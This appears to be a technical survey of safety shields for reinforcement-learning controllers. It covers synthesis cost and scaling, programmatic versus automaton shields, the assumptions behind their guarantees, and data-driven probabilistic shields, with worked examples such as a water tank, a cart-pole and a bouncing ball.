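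Suppose the robot reaches a junction where the policy continues working with probability 0.9 and goes to charge with probability 0.1, and let $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\theta = 0.05$. After eight visits without charging, the values for charging and working are both 0.9, so the robot charges with probability 0.5. After 170 visits without charging, the probability of working would fall to 0.05, so the shield removes that option and the robot has to charge, which resets the count to zero. The shield can therefore enforce progress without a fixed deadline in the requirement, although $\gamma$ and $\theta$ determine how long it waits.

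Anand and colleagues prove that the shielded policy satisfies the requirement if it starts in the winning region. Depending on the game used, this holds either on every run or with probability 1. Either way, the tool requires the possible transitions but not their probabilities. The earlier definition of minimal interference refers to violations in finite time, so a new one is needed. They show that for runs of any fixed length, $\gamma$ and $\theta$ can be set so that the shield reduces the probability of any acceptable run by at most a chosen amount.

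The published version of *Follow the STARs* (2026) tests the effect of $\gamma$ in 383 random grid worlds, where a robot earned rewards in one region and had to keep visiting another. A larger $\gamma$ produced more visits and less reward, and the trade-off was steeper when the two regions were far apart. The shield can also change $\gamma$ during operation, for instance when a battery runs low.

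These guarantees hold for finite models, but the grids that work for safety are poorly suited to liveness. For example, if a drone flies steadily at 0.3 metres per step through cells one metre wide, then from most positions it is still in the same cell one step later, so the game has a transition from the cell to itself. This extra transition can only make a safety shield more cautious, but in a liveness game the environment can choose it forever, so the solver cannot rule out that the drone never arrives.

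Leaving out such transitions removes the obstacle, but the proof then no longer holds. For a simulated lunar lander with eight state variables, Anand and colleagues used a two-dimensional grid of positions and assumed that each action moves the lander exactly one cell. With a well-chosen $\gamma$, the shielded lander landed safely on the pad in 87% of 200 simulations. A proof would need an abstraction that includes every possible movement for the safety part of the requirement and only reliable progress for the liveness part. They leave this to future work.

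## How does the cost grow with the size of the system?

A shield takes computation to synthesize before deployment, memory on the device to store the result, and computing time at every control step. A method can do well on one of these and be impractical on another. For example, looking up an entry in a table over a grid is almost instant, however long the table took to compute, but the table for a large system may not fit in any memory.

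### Counting cells and coefficients

With ten cells per axis, a system with $n$ state variables has $10^n$ cells. A polynomial of degree at most $d$ in $n$ variables has

$$\binom{n+d}{d}$$

coefficients, one for each product of powers that the degree allows.

| State variables | Cells, ten per axis | Coefficients, degree 4 | Coefficients, degree 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 15 | 45 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 70 | 495 |
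| 8 | 100 million | 495 | 12,870 |
| 16 | $10^{16}$ | 4,845 | 735,471 |

Going from 8 to 16 variables squares the number of cells in the grid, but multiplies the number of coefficients in a degree-4 polynomial by only about ten. With 16 variables, the polynomial takes 39 kilobytes at 8 bytes per coefficient, while the grid would take 1.25 petabytes even at one bit per cell.

The polynomial keeps this advantage only while its degree stays low. If the degree had to rise in step with the number of variables, the number of coefficients would grow exponentially too. A polynomial of degree 16 in 16 variables has 601,080,390 coefficients. Finer grids also need many more cells, since halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells by $2^n$, which is 16 for four variables and 65,536 for sixteen.

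Solving a game also takes more computation as the number of actions grows. If a controller has four continuous outputs and the designer picks three values for each, the solver has to evaluate 81 actions in every cell. By comparison, a linear law from seven state variables to four outputs has 28 coefficients.

The number of states also grows with how much a safety rule must remember. The water tank's valve rule needed six automaton states, which combined with the 100 water-level bands to give 600 pairs. Ten independent valves with the same rule would need $6^{10}$ automaton states, or about 60 million, before counting water levels. In the worst case, the size of a safety automaton grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

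### Synthesis times for programmatic shields

In 2019, Zhu and colleagues timed their method on a desktop computer, using 15 simulated systems with 2 to 18 variables. Synthesizing a shield took between 41 and 1,217 seconds, which was usually less than the 895 to 1,165 seconds needed to train the neural network it protected.

Within this range, the number of variables explains little of the difference:

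| System | Variables | Programs needed | Synthesis time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle suspension | 4 | 1 | 41 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | 3 | 1,107 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 4 | 998 s |
| Platoon of eight cars | 16 | 1 | 1,217 s |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 1 | 618 s |

The pendulum has the fewest variables but takes nearly the longest time. One likely reason is that a single linear law could not keep it within 23 degrees of upright. The procedure must fit another program each time it fails to find a certificate, so the total time depends heavily on how often it has to retry.

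These retries could bring back exponential growth. If each certified program covers only half of the initial range along every axis, covering all the initial states of a system with $n$ variables takes at least $2^n$ programs, which is 4 for two variables and 65,536 for sixteen. The eight-car platoon needed only one program, but the method doesn't guarantee this for other large systems.

### Why linear dynamics help

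Many of the benchmarks have dynamics that suit the method. The first five are linear, and their networks never violated the safety requirement in simulation. The platoon model comes from a paper on controlling linear systems, and the oscillator is large mostly because it includes a 16th-order filter. There is therefore little evidence about large systems with strongly nonlinear dynamics.

Linearity matters because the no-increase condition compares $E(s')$ with $E(s)$. If the dynamics and the program are both linear, each component of $s'$ is a linear function of $s$, so $E(s')$ has the same degree as $E(s)$. With cubic dynamics, such as the Duffing oscillator's, substituting $s'$ into a polynomial of degree 4 gives one of degree 12. For two variables, this raises the number of coefficients from 15 to 91, which is manageable. For sixteen, it raises the number from 4,845 to about 30 million.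 A continuous-time version of the condition uses the derivative of $E$ along the motion instead, which has degree 6 and, for sixteen variables, only 74,613 coefficients.

### What a higher degree costs

The experiment in which Zhu and colleagues varied the degree of the invariant, with its two-hour limit, also measured time.

| System | Degree | Verification time | Run-time overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
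| Pendulum | 2 | Over 2 hours | – |
| Pendulum | 4 | 22.6 s | 7.82% |
| Pendulum | 8 | 23.6 s | 8.79% |
| Self-driving car | 2 | Over 2 hours | – |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 24 s | 6.97% |
| Self-driving car | 8 | 25.1 s | 26.85% |
| Platoon of eight cars | 2 | 172.9 s | 8.36% |
| Platoon of eight cars | 4 | 540.2 s | 9.19% |
| Platoon of eight cars | 8 | Over 2 hours | – |

The failures have different causes. For the pendulum and the car, a polynomial of degree 2 takes little computation to find but is apparently too simple to separate the reachable states from the unsafe ones. For the platoon, degree 2 is enough, and a polynomial of degree 8 takes too much computation to find.

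The size of the semidefinite program explains the platoon's time-out. To express a degree-8 polynomial in 16 variables as a sum of squares, the solver needs a matrix $Q$ with 4,845 rows and columns, and matching the terms gives 735,471 equations. A standard solver builds a second matrix with one row and one column per equation. Unless the solver can exploit special structure, this second matrix takes about 4 terabytes in double precision, and the desktop had 64 gigabytes of memory. At degree 4, the second matrix takes less than 200 megabytes.

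The degree therefore has to suit both the safety problem and the computer. For a small system, the designer can try a higher degree, because going from 4 to 8 added about a second to verification. For the platoon, degree 4 was the highest tested degree that worked.

### Cost at run time

On the 15 benchmarks, predicting the next state and evaluating the polynomials added 2.03% to 21.31% to the running time of the unshielded system. The increase was largest for the oscillator, where the shield had to intervene very often.

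The percentage overhead also depends on the size of the network. The platoon's degree-4 polynomial can have 4,845 terms and the pendulum's has 15, yet the platoon had the lower overhead in the main benchmarks (6.05%, compared with 9.65%). Its network was several times larger, so the shield accounted for a smaller share of the computation. The pendulum's shield also had to check three invariants.

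A grid shield only has to find the cell that contains the current state and read the allowed actions from a table. The number of cells barely affects how long this takes, but it does affect memory. Storing two allowed-or-forbidden bits for each of 520,000 cells takes 130 kilobytes, which is negligible on a laptop but might matter on a small embedded controller.

### Are finite models too large?

Zhu and colleagues argued against using games because of the size of the finite models. They claimed that abstraction tools often take hours on four-variable systems, and cited TuLiP, a toolbox described in a 2016 paper, as evidence. They did not report running TuLiP on their own benchmarks.

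A rough calculation supports their figure. Brorholt and colleagues computed a cart-pole shield over two variables, with 30 cells per axis, in 0.512 seconds. Four variables at the same resolution would give 810,000 cells instead of 900. If the method samples four points per dimension, each cell and action would also need 256 simulations instead of 16. The computation would then take 14,400 times as long, or about two hours, which is inconvenient but feasible for something that runs once. Each further variable would multiply the time by 120, so a fifth would take about ten days and a sixth more than three years.

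But often only some of the system's variables affect how much computation a shield requires. Alshiekh and colleagues pointed out that the computation for their shield depends on the specification and a very abstract model, not on parts of the state that are irrelevant to safety. If the storage tank's policy also received the water temperature and the price of electricity, the game would still have 602 states.

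The cart-pole shield uses the same idea. The full system has four variables: the pole's angle and angular velocity, and the cart's position and velocity. The shield only has to keep the pole upright, and in the equations the pole's motion does not depend on the cart's position or velocity, so Brorholt and colleagues could leave those two variables out of the game without losing anything. This would not have worked if the requirement had also limited the cart's position.

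The claim about size therefore holds for systems in which many variables affect safety together. We can infer little from it about systems that have many variables but only a few that affect safety.

### Choosing better coordinates

For the variables that remain, a change of coordinates can reduce the number of cells. The bouncing ball from the earlier section is the most dramatic example. In the original coordinates, height $p$ and velocity $v$, both values change throughout each flight, so the ball keeps crossing cell boundaries, and each crossing can add spurious paths. Brorholt and colleagues replaced the height with the ball's mechanical energy, which for a ball of one kilogram is

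$$E_m = 9.81\,p + \tfrac{1}{2}v^2.$$

The ball's energy changes only when the ball bounces or the player hits it. A bounce that keeps 85 to 97% of the ball's speed keeps 72 to 94% of its energy. A dead ball has an energy below about 0.6, so the energy axis directly measures how close the ball is to being dead.

The game is solved as before, except for an extra translation when the method computes transitions. It maps the states of a cell back to the original coordinates, simulates them for one control period and maps the results forward again:

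$$\delta_T(t,a) = f\big(\delta_S(f^{-1}(t),a)\big),$$

where $f$ is the change of coordinates, and $\delta_S$ and $\delta_T$ give the next states in the old and new coordinates. The proof that a grid shield protects the real system carries over.

| System | Cells before | Cells after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 520,000 | 650 | 19 min | 1.3 s |
| Satellite | 176,400 | 27,300 | 2 min 41 s | 10 s |
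| Cart-pole | 900 | 400 | 0.512 s | 0.244 s |

Brorholt and colleagues chose the grid sizes by eye so that the shields looked similar before and after the change of coordinates, and neither version was strictly more permissive. The policies performed no worse under the new shields. With training in the original coordinates, the satellite's average reward was 1.499 under the new shield and 0.786 under the old one.

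To use the method, someone has to find a suitable transformation. Polar coordinates are a natural choice for the satellite, because it moves in circles and its distance from the centre stays constant unless it steers. Even a reasonable choice can fail. For example, describing the ball by its energy and height leaves no safe cells, because these values don't determine whether it is rising or falling. The preimage $f^{-1}(t)$ then contains states with opposite velocities, and the game has to allow for both.

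For the cart-pole, Brorholt and colleagues knew of no useful conserved quantity, so they looked for the shape of the safe region instead. On the 20 by 20 grid that had ended with no safe cells, stopping after three rounds of deletion left a rough curved band. They fitted a cubic polynomial through its middle,

$$p(\theta) = -141.6953\,\theta^3 - 4.5508\,\theta,$$

and replaced the angular velocity $\omega$ with its distance from this curve, $\omega - p(\theta)$. In the new coordinates, the band is flatter and a 20 by 20 grid works. The gain is small compared with the ball's, though the original problem was already easy.

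All three shields cover only two dimensions, so these results don't show what happens with more. A transformation reduces the number of cells per axis, but the total still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For the ball, the transformation reduced the grid from the equivalent of about 720 cells per axis to about 25. If a four-variable system allowed the same saving on every axis, its grid would shrink from an infeasible 270 billion cells to a routine 422,500. With sixteen variables, even 25 cells per axis would be far too many.

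### Splitting the problem

Another way to reduce the computation is to build several small shields. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) does this for finite models in which the policy cannot observe the whole state. The shield has to consider every state the system might be in, given what the policy has observed so far. This set is called a belief support. A model with $N$ states has up to $2^N - 1$ belief supports, so the computation can grow exponentially with $N$, even if the model has only one variable.

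An 8-by-8 grid world has 64 positions and up to $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ belief supports. Dividing it into four 4-by-4 quadrants leaves 16 positions and at most 65,535 belief supports in each, or 262,140 in total. The saving is smaller in practice because the quadrants have to overlap slightly. Carr and colleagues add to each part every state that the system can reach from it in one step. The local model stops at these border states, where the shield for the neighbouring part takes over. The parts also have to exchange information about where the system might be, since otherwise a shield could take over without the information needed to determine which states to guard against.

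They report safe learning in environments two orders of magnitude larger than other model-based methods could handle. The method needs a problem that can be divided naturally into parts. Their examples include dividing a large area into smaller ones, separating an agent's position from that of a moving obstacle, and treating fuel and collisions as separate problems.

This result doesn't transfer directly to the grids of continuous systems. Cutting a fully observed grid into four blocks leaves the total number of cells unchanged, and a safety game takes time proportional to its size, so the split gains little beyond letting the blocks run in parallel. A grid gets much smaller only if the designer can separate the variables. For example, each car in a platoon might be able to keep its distance as long as the car ahead brakes no harder than an agreed limit. Eight games with three variables each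 would then replace one game with sixteen, reducing $10^{16}$ cells to 8,000. Carr and colleagues mention related work on multi-agent systems that constructs independent shields from assumptions of this kind. Such shields are less permissive, because every car has to allow for the hardest braking within the limit.

### When the requirement changes

Synthesis time matters more if engineers have to repeat it. Zhu and colleagues tested this by changing three systems after training. They lengthened the cart-pole's pole, made the pendulum heavier in one test and longer in another, and put an obstacle in the self-driving car's path. New shields took between 239 and 581 seconds to synthesize, while the larger networks in this experiment had taken at least 1,500 seconds to train. Replacing the shield is faster than retraining, but several minutes is far too long if the car detects the obstacle while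 driving.

A game solver can reuse some of its earlier work if the new requirement only adds unsafe states, because every state that was losing before is still losing. The solver can start from the old winning region, remove the new unsafe states and continue deleting losing states. If the designer knows the possible obstacles in advance, the solver can compute a winning region for each one before deployment, then start from the intersection of the regions for the obstacles that are present.

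The solver starts from the intersection of the winning regions, which can still contain unsafe states. For example, if a car can avoid one obstacle only by steering left and another only by steering right, its state is in both winning regions, but no action avoids both obstacles. The solver has to delete such states, and possibly others that lead to them, so some computation remains at run time.

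For programmatic shields, the outcome depends on whether the invariants belong to the same fallback program. If one program has an invariant for each requirement, the intersection of these invariants is also an invariant, because the program's action keeps the system in all of them. No further states need to be deleted, but the current state must lie in the intersection. If the invariants belong to different programs, their intersection may not be an invariant, and the search has to start again.

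### A cheaper programmatic shield

Programmatic shields have become cheaper as well. Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, present a method called Aegis that does without the high-degree polynomial. At run time, the shield computes the action $K(s)$ of a linear law and compares it with the network's action $c$. It uses

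$$c \ \text{ if } |c - K(s)| \le \lambda, \qquad \text{otherwise } K(s).$$

For a quadcopter, the law is $-0.48\,\eta - 1.29\,\omega$ and the threshold $\lambda$ is 0.59. The shield consists of these three numbers, whereas the method of Zhu and colleagues produced a 15-term polynomial and a linear law for the same system. The new shield also doesn't have to predict the next state.

Synthesis has four stages:

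1. Approximate the dynamics by a linear model. Aegis changes each variable slightly in both directions and measures how the system responds, so it doesn't need the equations.
2. Compute an initial law with the linear-quadratic regulator, the classical design that ignores unsafe states.
3. Find all the initial states from which the law keeps the linear model safe forever. If some initial states are missing, adjust the law on those states and repeat.
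4. Choose the threshold $\lambda$ by running simulations with different values.

In the third stage, Aegis avoids the search for a barrier polynomial. The safe region must be defined by linear inequalities, as a box is. Under a linear law, the condition that the state is safe after $k$ steps is then also a set of linear inequalities on the starting state. Aegis adds these sets one step at a time and stops when a further step adds no new constraint. Checking this requires only linear programming, which takes much less computation than semidefinite programming.

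For the threshold, Aegis uses Bayesian optimization, a search method for functions that are expensive to evaluate. It minimizes

$$\log(V+1) - \frac{V^*}{I+1},$$

where $V$ is the number of violations, $I$ the number of interventions and $V^*$ the number of interventions that were necessary. A low threshold overrides the network too often, and a high one lets unsafe actions through.

Shi and colleagues compared Aegis with the older method on eight control tasks with two to seven state variables: a quadcopter, two versions each of the pendulum, the cart-pole and the self-driving car, and a platoon of four cars. The unshielded networks failed in 7.9% of runs on average. Neither shield allowed any violation in 1,000 runs per system.

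| Average over eight systems | Zhu and colleagues | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis time | 337 s | 112 s |
| Added running time | 2.76 s | 1.28 s |
| Added memory | 3.34 MB | 0.85 MB |
| Interventions | 473 | 313 |

The synthesis result is probably the most useful of these. The older method also slowed down as the networks grew, while Aegis took about the same time at every size. Shi and colleagues attribute the slowdown to constraint solving, but the constraints describe the program and the dynamics, not the network. A more likely cause is that fitting the program requires querying the network repeatedly, which Zhu and colleagues had said took the most time on their simpler benchmarks. Aegis uses the network only to set the threshold.

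The run-time savings are small in absolute terms. Even if 2.76 seconds refers to a single run of 5,000 steps, the older shield adds only about half a millisecond per step. The memory figures reflect the software more than the shields, since a degree-4 polynomial in seven variables fits in less than 3 kilobytes.

The average number of interventions depends heavily on one system. On the first version of the cart-pole, interventions fell from 1,941 to 1,133, which accounts for almost two thirds of the total reduction. On the platoon they fell from 18 to 17. Despite the fewer interventions, the networks settled more slowly with Aegis, taking 23.6 steps on average compared with 13.3 without a shield. This is close to the 25.1 steps the Aegis shields took alone, because Aegis keeps the networks close to a linear law.

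Aegis needs less computation partly because it proves less. It verifies the linear law but chooses the threshold by simulation, so there is no proof that an action within $\lambda$ of the law is safe. The choice of threshold matters, because with random thresholds the shielded systems failed in 11.7% of runs, more often than the networks did without a shield. It might be possible to prove safety by treating the permitted difference as a disturbance of size at most $\lambda$ and checking that the linear law can withstand it. Synthesis would then take somewhat more computation and might require a smaller threshold.

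### No common benchmark

None of these studies runs an automaton shield and a programmatic shield on the same problem. Shi and colleagues compare two programmatic shields, and Brorholt and colleagues compare two grids.

Both lines of work use the cart-pole, but the tasks differ too much for the times to be compared directly. Zhu and colleagues needed 998 seconds to obtain a certificate for a system with four variables and a continuous force, in which the pole had to stay within 30 degrees of upright and the cart within 0.3 metres of its starting point. The half-second grid shield covers two variables and two possible forces, keeps the pole within 12 degrees and doesn't limit the cart's position. It also relies on sampled transitions, so it has no proof.

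## What exactly is guaranteed, and under which assumptions?

Both kinds of shield come with a theorem that holds for every run, including those with rare events. How useful the theorem is depends on its assumptions about the physical system, the sensors and the computation that produced the shield.

For an automaton shield, suppose that:

- the abstraction allows every sequence of actions and labels that the real system can produce;
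- the shield receives the correct label at every step, and the system executes the action that the shield passes on;
- the game starts in the winning region.

Then every run satisfies the specification, and the shield always has at least one action to offer.

For a programmatic shield with invariant $\varphi$, suppose that:

- each sampled state follows from the previous one by $s' = s + t\,(f(s,a) + d)$, where $d$ stays within stated bounds;
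- the invariant's polynomial satisfies the barrier conditions exactly, for every $d$ within the bounds;
- the shield knows the current state and lets the network act only if every possible next state lies in $\varphi$;
- the run starts in one of the initial states.

Then no sampled state is ever unsafe.

Both conclusions hold for unlimited time because the inductions behind them extend to any number of steps. They also hold for any policy, even one with random weights or one trained to cause a crash, because the inductions don't depend on how the policy chooses actions.

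### Discrete steps and continuous motion

The equation in the programmatic theorem is Euler's method, which assumes that the state keeps changing at its initial rate for the whole time step. This assumption can cause a shield to allow an unsafe action. Suppose the car heading for the cliff is 61 metres from the edge and moving at 20 metres per second, and the policy chooses to accelerate at 5 m/s² for the next half second. Euler's method predicts that the car will cover 10 metres, which leaves 51. At its new speed of 22.5 metres per second, the car needs 50.6 metres to stop, so a shield that relies on this prediction allows the action. But the car speeds up during the step and actually covers 10.6 metres. That leaves 50.4 metres, so the car goes over the edge even with full braking.

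The error in the car's position is at most $\tfrac12 t^2$ times its largest acceleration. With the steps of 0.01 seconds that Zhu and colleagues use, this bound would be a quarter of a millimetre. Even an error this small matters in a proof for unlimited time, because it may recur at every step. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that Euler's method can be poor for highly nonlinear systems and mention more precise alternatives, such as Runge–Kutta methods, but these only reduce the error. A proof about the real system therefore needs a bound on the error, which the designer can add to the disturbance. The no-increase condition may then be too strict, as in the earlier scalar example, in which case the weaker condition of Kong and colleagues would be a better choice.

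Replacing trigonometric functions with polynomials adds another error. The pendulum's gravity term is proportional to $\sin\eta$. The cubic approximation $\eta - \eta^3/6$ is accurate to within 0.0004 up to 30 degrees, but at 90 degrees it gives 0.925 instead of 1. A pendulum in this model falls more slowly than a real one, so the approximation underestimates the danger. The error is at most $|\eta|^5/120$ and can also be included in the disturbance.

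The theorem doesn't cover what happens between sampled states, even if every sampled state is predicted perfectly. A drone flying at 10 metres per second moves 10 centimetres in a hundredth of a second, so it could hit a thin cable between two samples. An automaton shield has the same gap if its labels describe only the sampled states. The water tank avoids this gap because the level never falls while the valve is open and never rises while it is closed, so the highest and lowest levels in each second occur at its start or end.

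One remedy is to model continuous time directly. Mitsch's *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* describes the control loop as a game in which the controller picks an action, an adversary picks the disturbance, and the system then follows a differential equation for at most $T$ seconds. The system may stop following the equation at any moment within that limit, so a safety proof has to cover all the states along the way. KeYmaera X, an existing theorem prover, can check such proofs. The paper is a proposal without experiments, so it does not show how much manual work a proof would take for a system with many variables.

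### Where do the disturbance bounds come from?

Zhu and colleagues assume that one can estimate tight bounds on the disturbance at run time by fitting a normal distribution. But a normal distribution is unbounded, so any finite bounds exclude part of its tails. The table below shows how often a single normally distributed disturbance would exceed its bounds in a system that takes 100 independent steps per second.

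| Bounds, in standard deviations | Chance of exceeding them per step | Average time between such steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27% | 4 seconds |
| 4 | 0.0063% | 3 minutes |
| 5 | 0.000057% | 5 hours |
| 6 | 0.0000002% | 2 months |

The theorem no longer applies to a run once a step falls outside the bounds. Such a step need not cause an accident, since the state may be far from the edge of the invariant. Real disturbances can also be worse than the table suggests, because a gust of wind lasts for many steps and the bounds may fail many times in a row.

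Wider bounds make the shield more restrictive. In the scalar example $x' = 1.2x + a + d$ with $|a| \le 0.5$, suppose that $|d| \le D$. The largest controlled invariant set is then

$$|x| \le 2.5 - 5D,$$

as long as $D$ is at most about 0.42. Doubling the bound from 0.1 to 0.2 shrinks the set from $|x| \le 2$ to $|x| \le 1.5$, and above 0.42 no controlled invariant set exists.

The proof is completed before the bounds are estimated at run time. If a new estimate is larger than the bound in the proof, the engineers need a new certificate and usually a new shield.

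### One predicted state is not enough

The published run-time rule of Zhu and colleagues checks a single predicted state, which is not enough under disturbances. In the earlier scalar system, the law $-0.4x$ has the certified interval $|x| \le 1.25$. If the network's action leads to a predicted value of 1.2, the rule accepts the action because 1.2 is inside the interval, but a disturbance of 0.1 can then move the system to 1.3. At 1.3, the law requires a push of 0.52, more than the available 0.5, and the certificate no longer applies.

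The correct rule accepts an action only if the worst possible next state is still inside:

$$\max_{d}\, E\big(s + t\,(f(s,a)+d)\big) \le 0.$$

In the example, the predicted value must therefore lie between −1.15 and 1.15. For a polynomial in many variables, computing the maximum at every step may take too long. The designer can instead calculate in advance how much the disturbance can raise $E$, and require the predicted state to satisfy $E \le -m$ for a suitable margin $m$. With $E(x) = x^2 - 1.5625$, a margin of 0.24 gives the same limits of ±1.15.

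Adding a margin for disturbances to the shield's check restricts the network's actions further, but not the fallback program's, because the program's proof already covers every disturbance. An automaton shield doesn't need this margin, because the game used to construct it already covers every response of the environment.

### Rounding errors in the certificate

Floating-point rounding in semidefinite solvers can invalidate a proof. In the room example, the matrix for the no-increase condition had 363 as its first entry. If the solver returned 362.9999 instead, the polynomial that the matrix represents would equal −0.0001 at 22 degrees. The polynomial would then not be a sum of squares, so the proof would fail even though the program is safe.

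Exact checking repairs this in three steps:

1. Round the coefficients of $E$ to fractions and keep them fixed from then on.
2. Compute $E(s) - E(s')$ exactly, and adjust the matrix $Q$ until $z^\top Q z$ agrees with it term by term.
3. Check that $Q$ is positive semidefinite by Gaussian elimination with fractions. No pivot may be negative, and a zero pivot must have only zeros in its remaining row.

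For the room, the second step restores the entry 363. The pivots are then 363 and

$$0.75 - \frac{16.5^2}{363} = 0,$$

so the proof is valid, but with nothing to spare. In a larger problem, the adjustment in the second step could easily push a pivot below zero. It is therefore safer to ask the solver for a slightly stricter condition than necessary, which leaves room for the adjustment. The same procedure works for the other two barrier conditions.

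Another option is to check the barrier conditions with a solver for logical formulas over real numbers. Once $E$ is fixed, each condition has no unknown coefficients, and such a solver can decide it exactly, although this can take very long with many variables. Zhu and colleagues use a solver of this type, Z3, only for the coverage check. They compute the invariants with Mosek, a numerical solver, so an exact coverage check doesn't show that the barrier conditions hold exactly.

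The deployed shield must also use the same coefficients that were verified. The published polynomials for the Duffing oscillator, for instance, are rounded to one decimal place, so anyone who copies them would need to verify the rounded versions. A game solver avoids this problem because it works with finite lists of states, though rounding can still affect the tool that computes the transitions.

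### Who proves the abstraction?

The game solver takes the abstraction as given, so someone must show separately that it includes all real behaviour. This was easy for the grid worlds of Alshiekh and colleagues, because they were already finite and the abstraction could be exact. For the water tank, the abstraction follows from the stated flow rates. If wear raises the outflow from 1 to 1.5 litres per second, the solver's result still holds for the original flow rates, but the real tank can run dry, because the shield allows closing the valve at 4 litres and 4.5 litres could leave over the next three seconds.

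Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for an approximate model the main downside of their approach. They argue that a model is unavoidable whenever the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment, because the shield could not otherwise determine which actions to forbid. This seems right, and it applies equally to programmatic shields. If a tool computes the abstraction from differential equations, the automaton shield, like a programmatic shield, depends on those equations and the disturbance bounds, and it also depends on the tool.

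When the transitions come from sampling, as in the grids of Brorholt and colleagues, the theorem holds only for the sampled game. For the real system, there is only a statistical estimate, based on a million test runs with random actions. This estimate covers one policy and runs of one length, so safety is no longer guaranteed for every policy or for unlimited time. A trained policy might keep returning to the few states where the sampled game lacks a transition, and fail far more often than random actions did.

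Missing transitions are dangerous only when they lead out of the winning region. A grid shield looks up the cell that contains the current state, so if the system unexpectedly moves to another cell in the region, the shield still has safe actions for that cell.

### What happens when a premise fails

The two kinds of shield behave very differently when their assumptions fail. If an observation contradicts the abstraction, the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues enters the paradise state, where it allows every action for the rest of the run.

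A small sensor error can cause this. Suppose the water level falls from 5.2 to 4.3 litres in one second, but the gauge shows 3.9. The shield receives band 5 followed by band 3. The abstraction allows a drop of only one band per second, so the game moves to the paradise state and the protection ends without warning. Counting such cases as won helps the solver, but is a bad rule once the shield is running. The designer can widen the abstraction to include the gauge's error, or make the shield raise an alarm and restart from the latest reading.

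The programs of Zhu and colleagues end with a branch that says only "abort" for states outside all the invariants. The network may still act from such a state if the predicted next state is back inside an invariant. Otherwise, the shield has no certified action. In the scalar example, a full push from 1.3 would bring the system back to 1.16 or less, but the certificate for the law $-0.4x$ does not cover this push. Aborting at least makes the failure visible, but the designer of a drone still has to decide what the motors should do next if this happens in flight.

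It helps to detect a broken assumption before the state leaves the safe set. Mitsch proposes doing this with ModelPlex, which turns a formal model into conditions that a computer can check quickly against sensor readings. If the system's behaviour doesn't fit the model, the monitor switches to a fallback strategy. In the scalar example, suppose the system moves from 0.3 to 0.51 without any push. The model predicts 0.36, so the disturbance was 0.15, above its bound of 0.1. A shield that checks only the invariant would not react, because the state is still far from the edge at 1.25. The alarm gives the system time to stop or slow down, but it doesn't provide a new guarantee, because the proof of the fallback strategy usually relies on the same model.

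### Training under a shield

The theorems hold for any policy, so they also hold during training as long as the shield exists before training starts. Automaton shields and REVEL's handwritten first shield both meet this condition.

In the driving experiment of Alshiekh and colleagues, a car learned to circle a block without touching the walls. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In the water tank experiment, two learning algorithms found an optimal policy without the shield, but did so considerably sooner with it. In the video game Seaquest, the shield did not affect performance. A shield can therefore speed up learning by removing bad choices, at least in some small problems.

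The convergence argument of Alshiekh and colleagues treats the system and the shield together as one MDP, whose states are pairs of a system state and a shield state. With a preemptive shield, this MDP lacks the unsafe actions. With a post-posed shield, choosing an unsafe action has the same consequences as choosing its replacement. The replacement rule therefore has to stay fixed. If the replacement for full throttle changed from coasting to braking halfway through training, the same choice in the same state would have different results.

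If the requirement is an invariance property and the latest label determines the state of the abstraction, the shield needs no memory, so the learner needs to observe only the system's state, not the shield's.

The convergence result guarantees only that the algorithm converges to the best policy the shield allows, which can be worse than the best safe policy if the abstraction is coarse. Convergence proofs also tend to cover simple methods, such as Q-learning with a table of values. Deep reinforcement learning has no general proof of this kind, even without a shield. The convergence argument also applies to a programmatic shield that stays fixed during training, but it doesn't apply directly to REVEL, whose shield changes as the network learns.

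### Unknown probabilities

Two papers from 2026 replace the known model with one learned from data. Their guarantees are probabilistic, and each has its own premises.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the risk-budget shield described earlier, which needed exact transition probabilities. They sample each action in each state many times and compute an interval for every transition probability. The shield then assumes the worst probabilities within these intervals. For every safe state $s$, its risk bound $\beta$ must satisfy

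$$\beta(s) \ge \min_a \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,\beta(s'),$$

where $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ contains all the probability distributions that fit the intervals. The policy has to divide its remaining risk in a way that works for all of these distributions.

The resulting guarantee contains two probabilities. With 95% confidence, for example, the samples produce a shield under which every policy violates the specification with probability at most $p$. This means that if engineers repeated the whole procedure with new samples, at least 95% of the shields would meet that limit. The others might not, and engineers could not tell whether a particular shield meets it.

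Narrow intervals require many samples. Suppose a model has 1,000 possible transitions and the overall confidence is 95%, so each interval may be wrong with probability at most 0.005%. After 100 trials of an action without an accident, the probability of an accident could still be as high as 10%. After 10,000, the upper limit is about 0.1%. Because no number of trials can prove that a transition is impossible, the method requires either a list of all possible transitions or a known minimum probability for any transition that exists.

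The experiments by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues cover two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples per action and state. Shields built from the estimated probabilities alone often missed the required safety level with small and medium samples. The robust shields met it but earned less reward when data were scarce, and for one version of Pacman the smallest samples produced no shield. The samples came from a simulator, so the guarantee applies to a physical system only as far as the simulator is accurate.

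The theory also requires a finite safety abstraction in which the current label and the action determine the probabilities of the next label. The water tank's one-litre bands don't satisfy this, because the level is more likely to drop out of band 3 from 3.1 litres than from 3.9.

In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) look for a set of continuous states within which some policy, choosing from finitely many actions, can keep the system for $N$ steps with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Their method resembles solving a safety game. For each state in the current set, it estimates from data how likely the system is to stay in the set, subtracts a margin that is larger where data are sparse, and removes the state if the result is below $1-\varepsilon$. It repeats this until no more states are removed.

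A set found this way may perform well partly because of luck in the data. The final set is therefore tested on new data from independent runs, which must not be used in the search or in training the policy. If the set passes, it is certified with a chosen confidence $\eta$. Every later update of the shield requires another test on new data.

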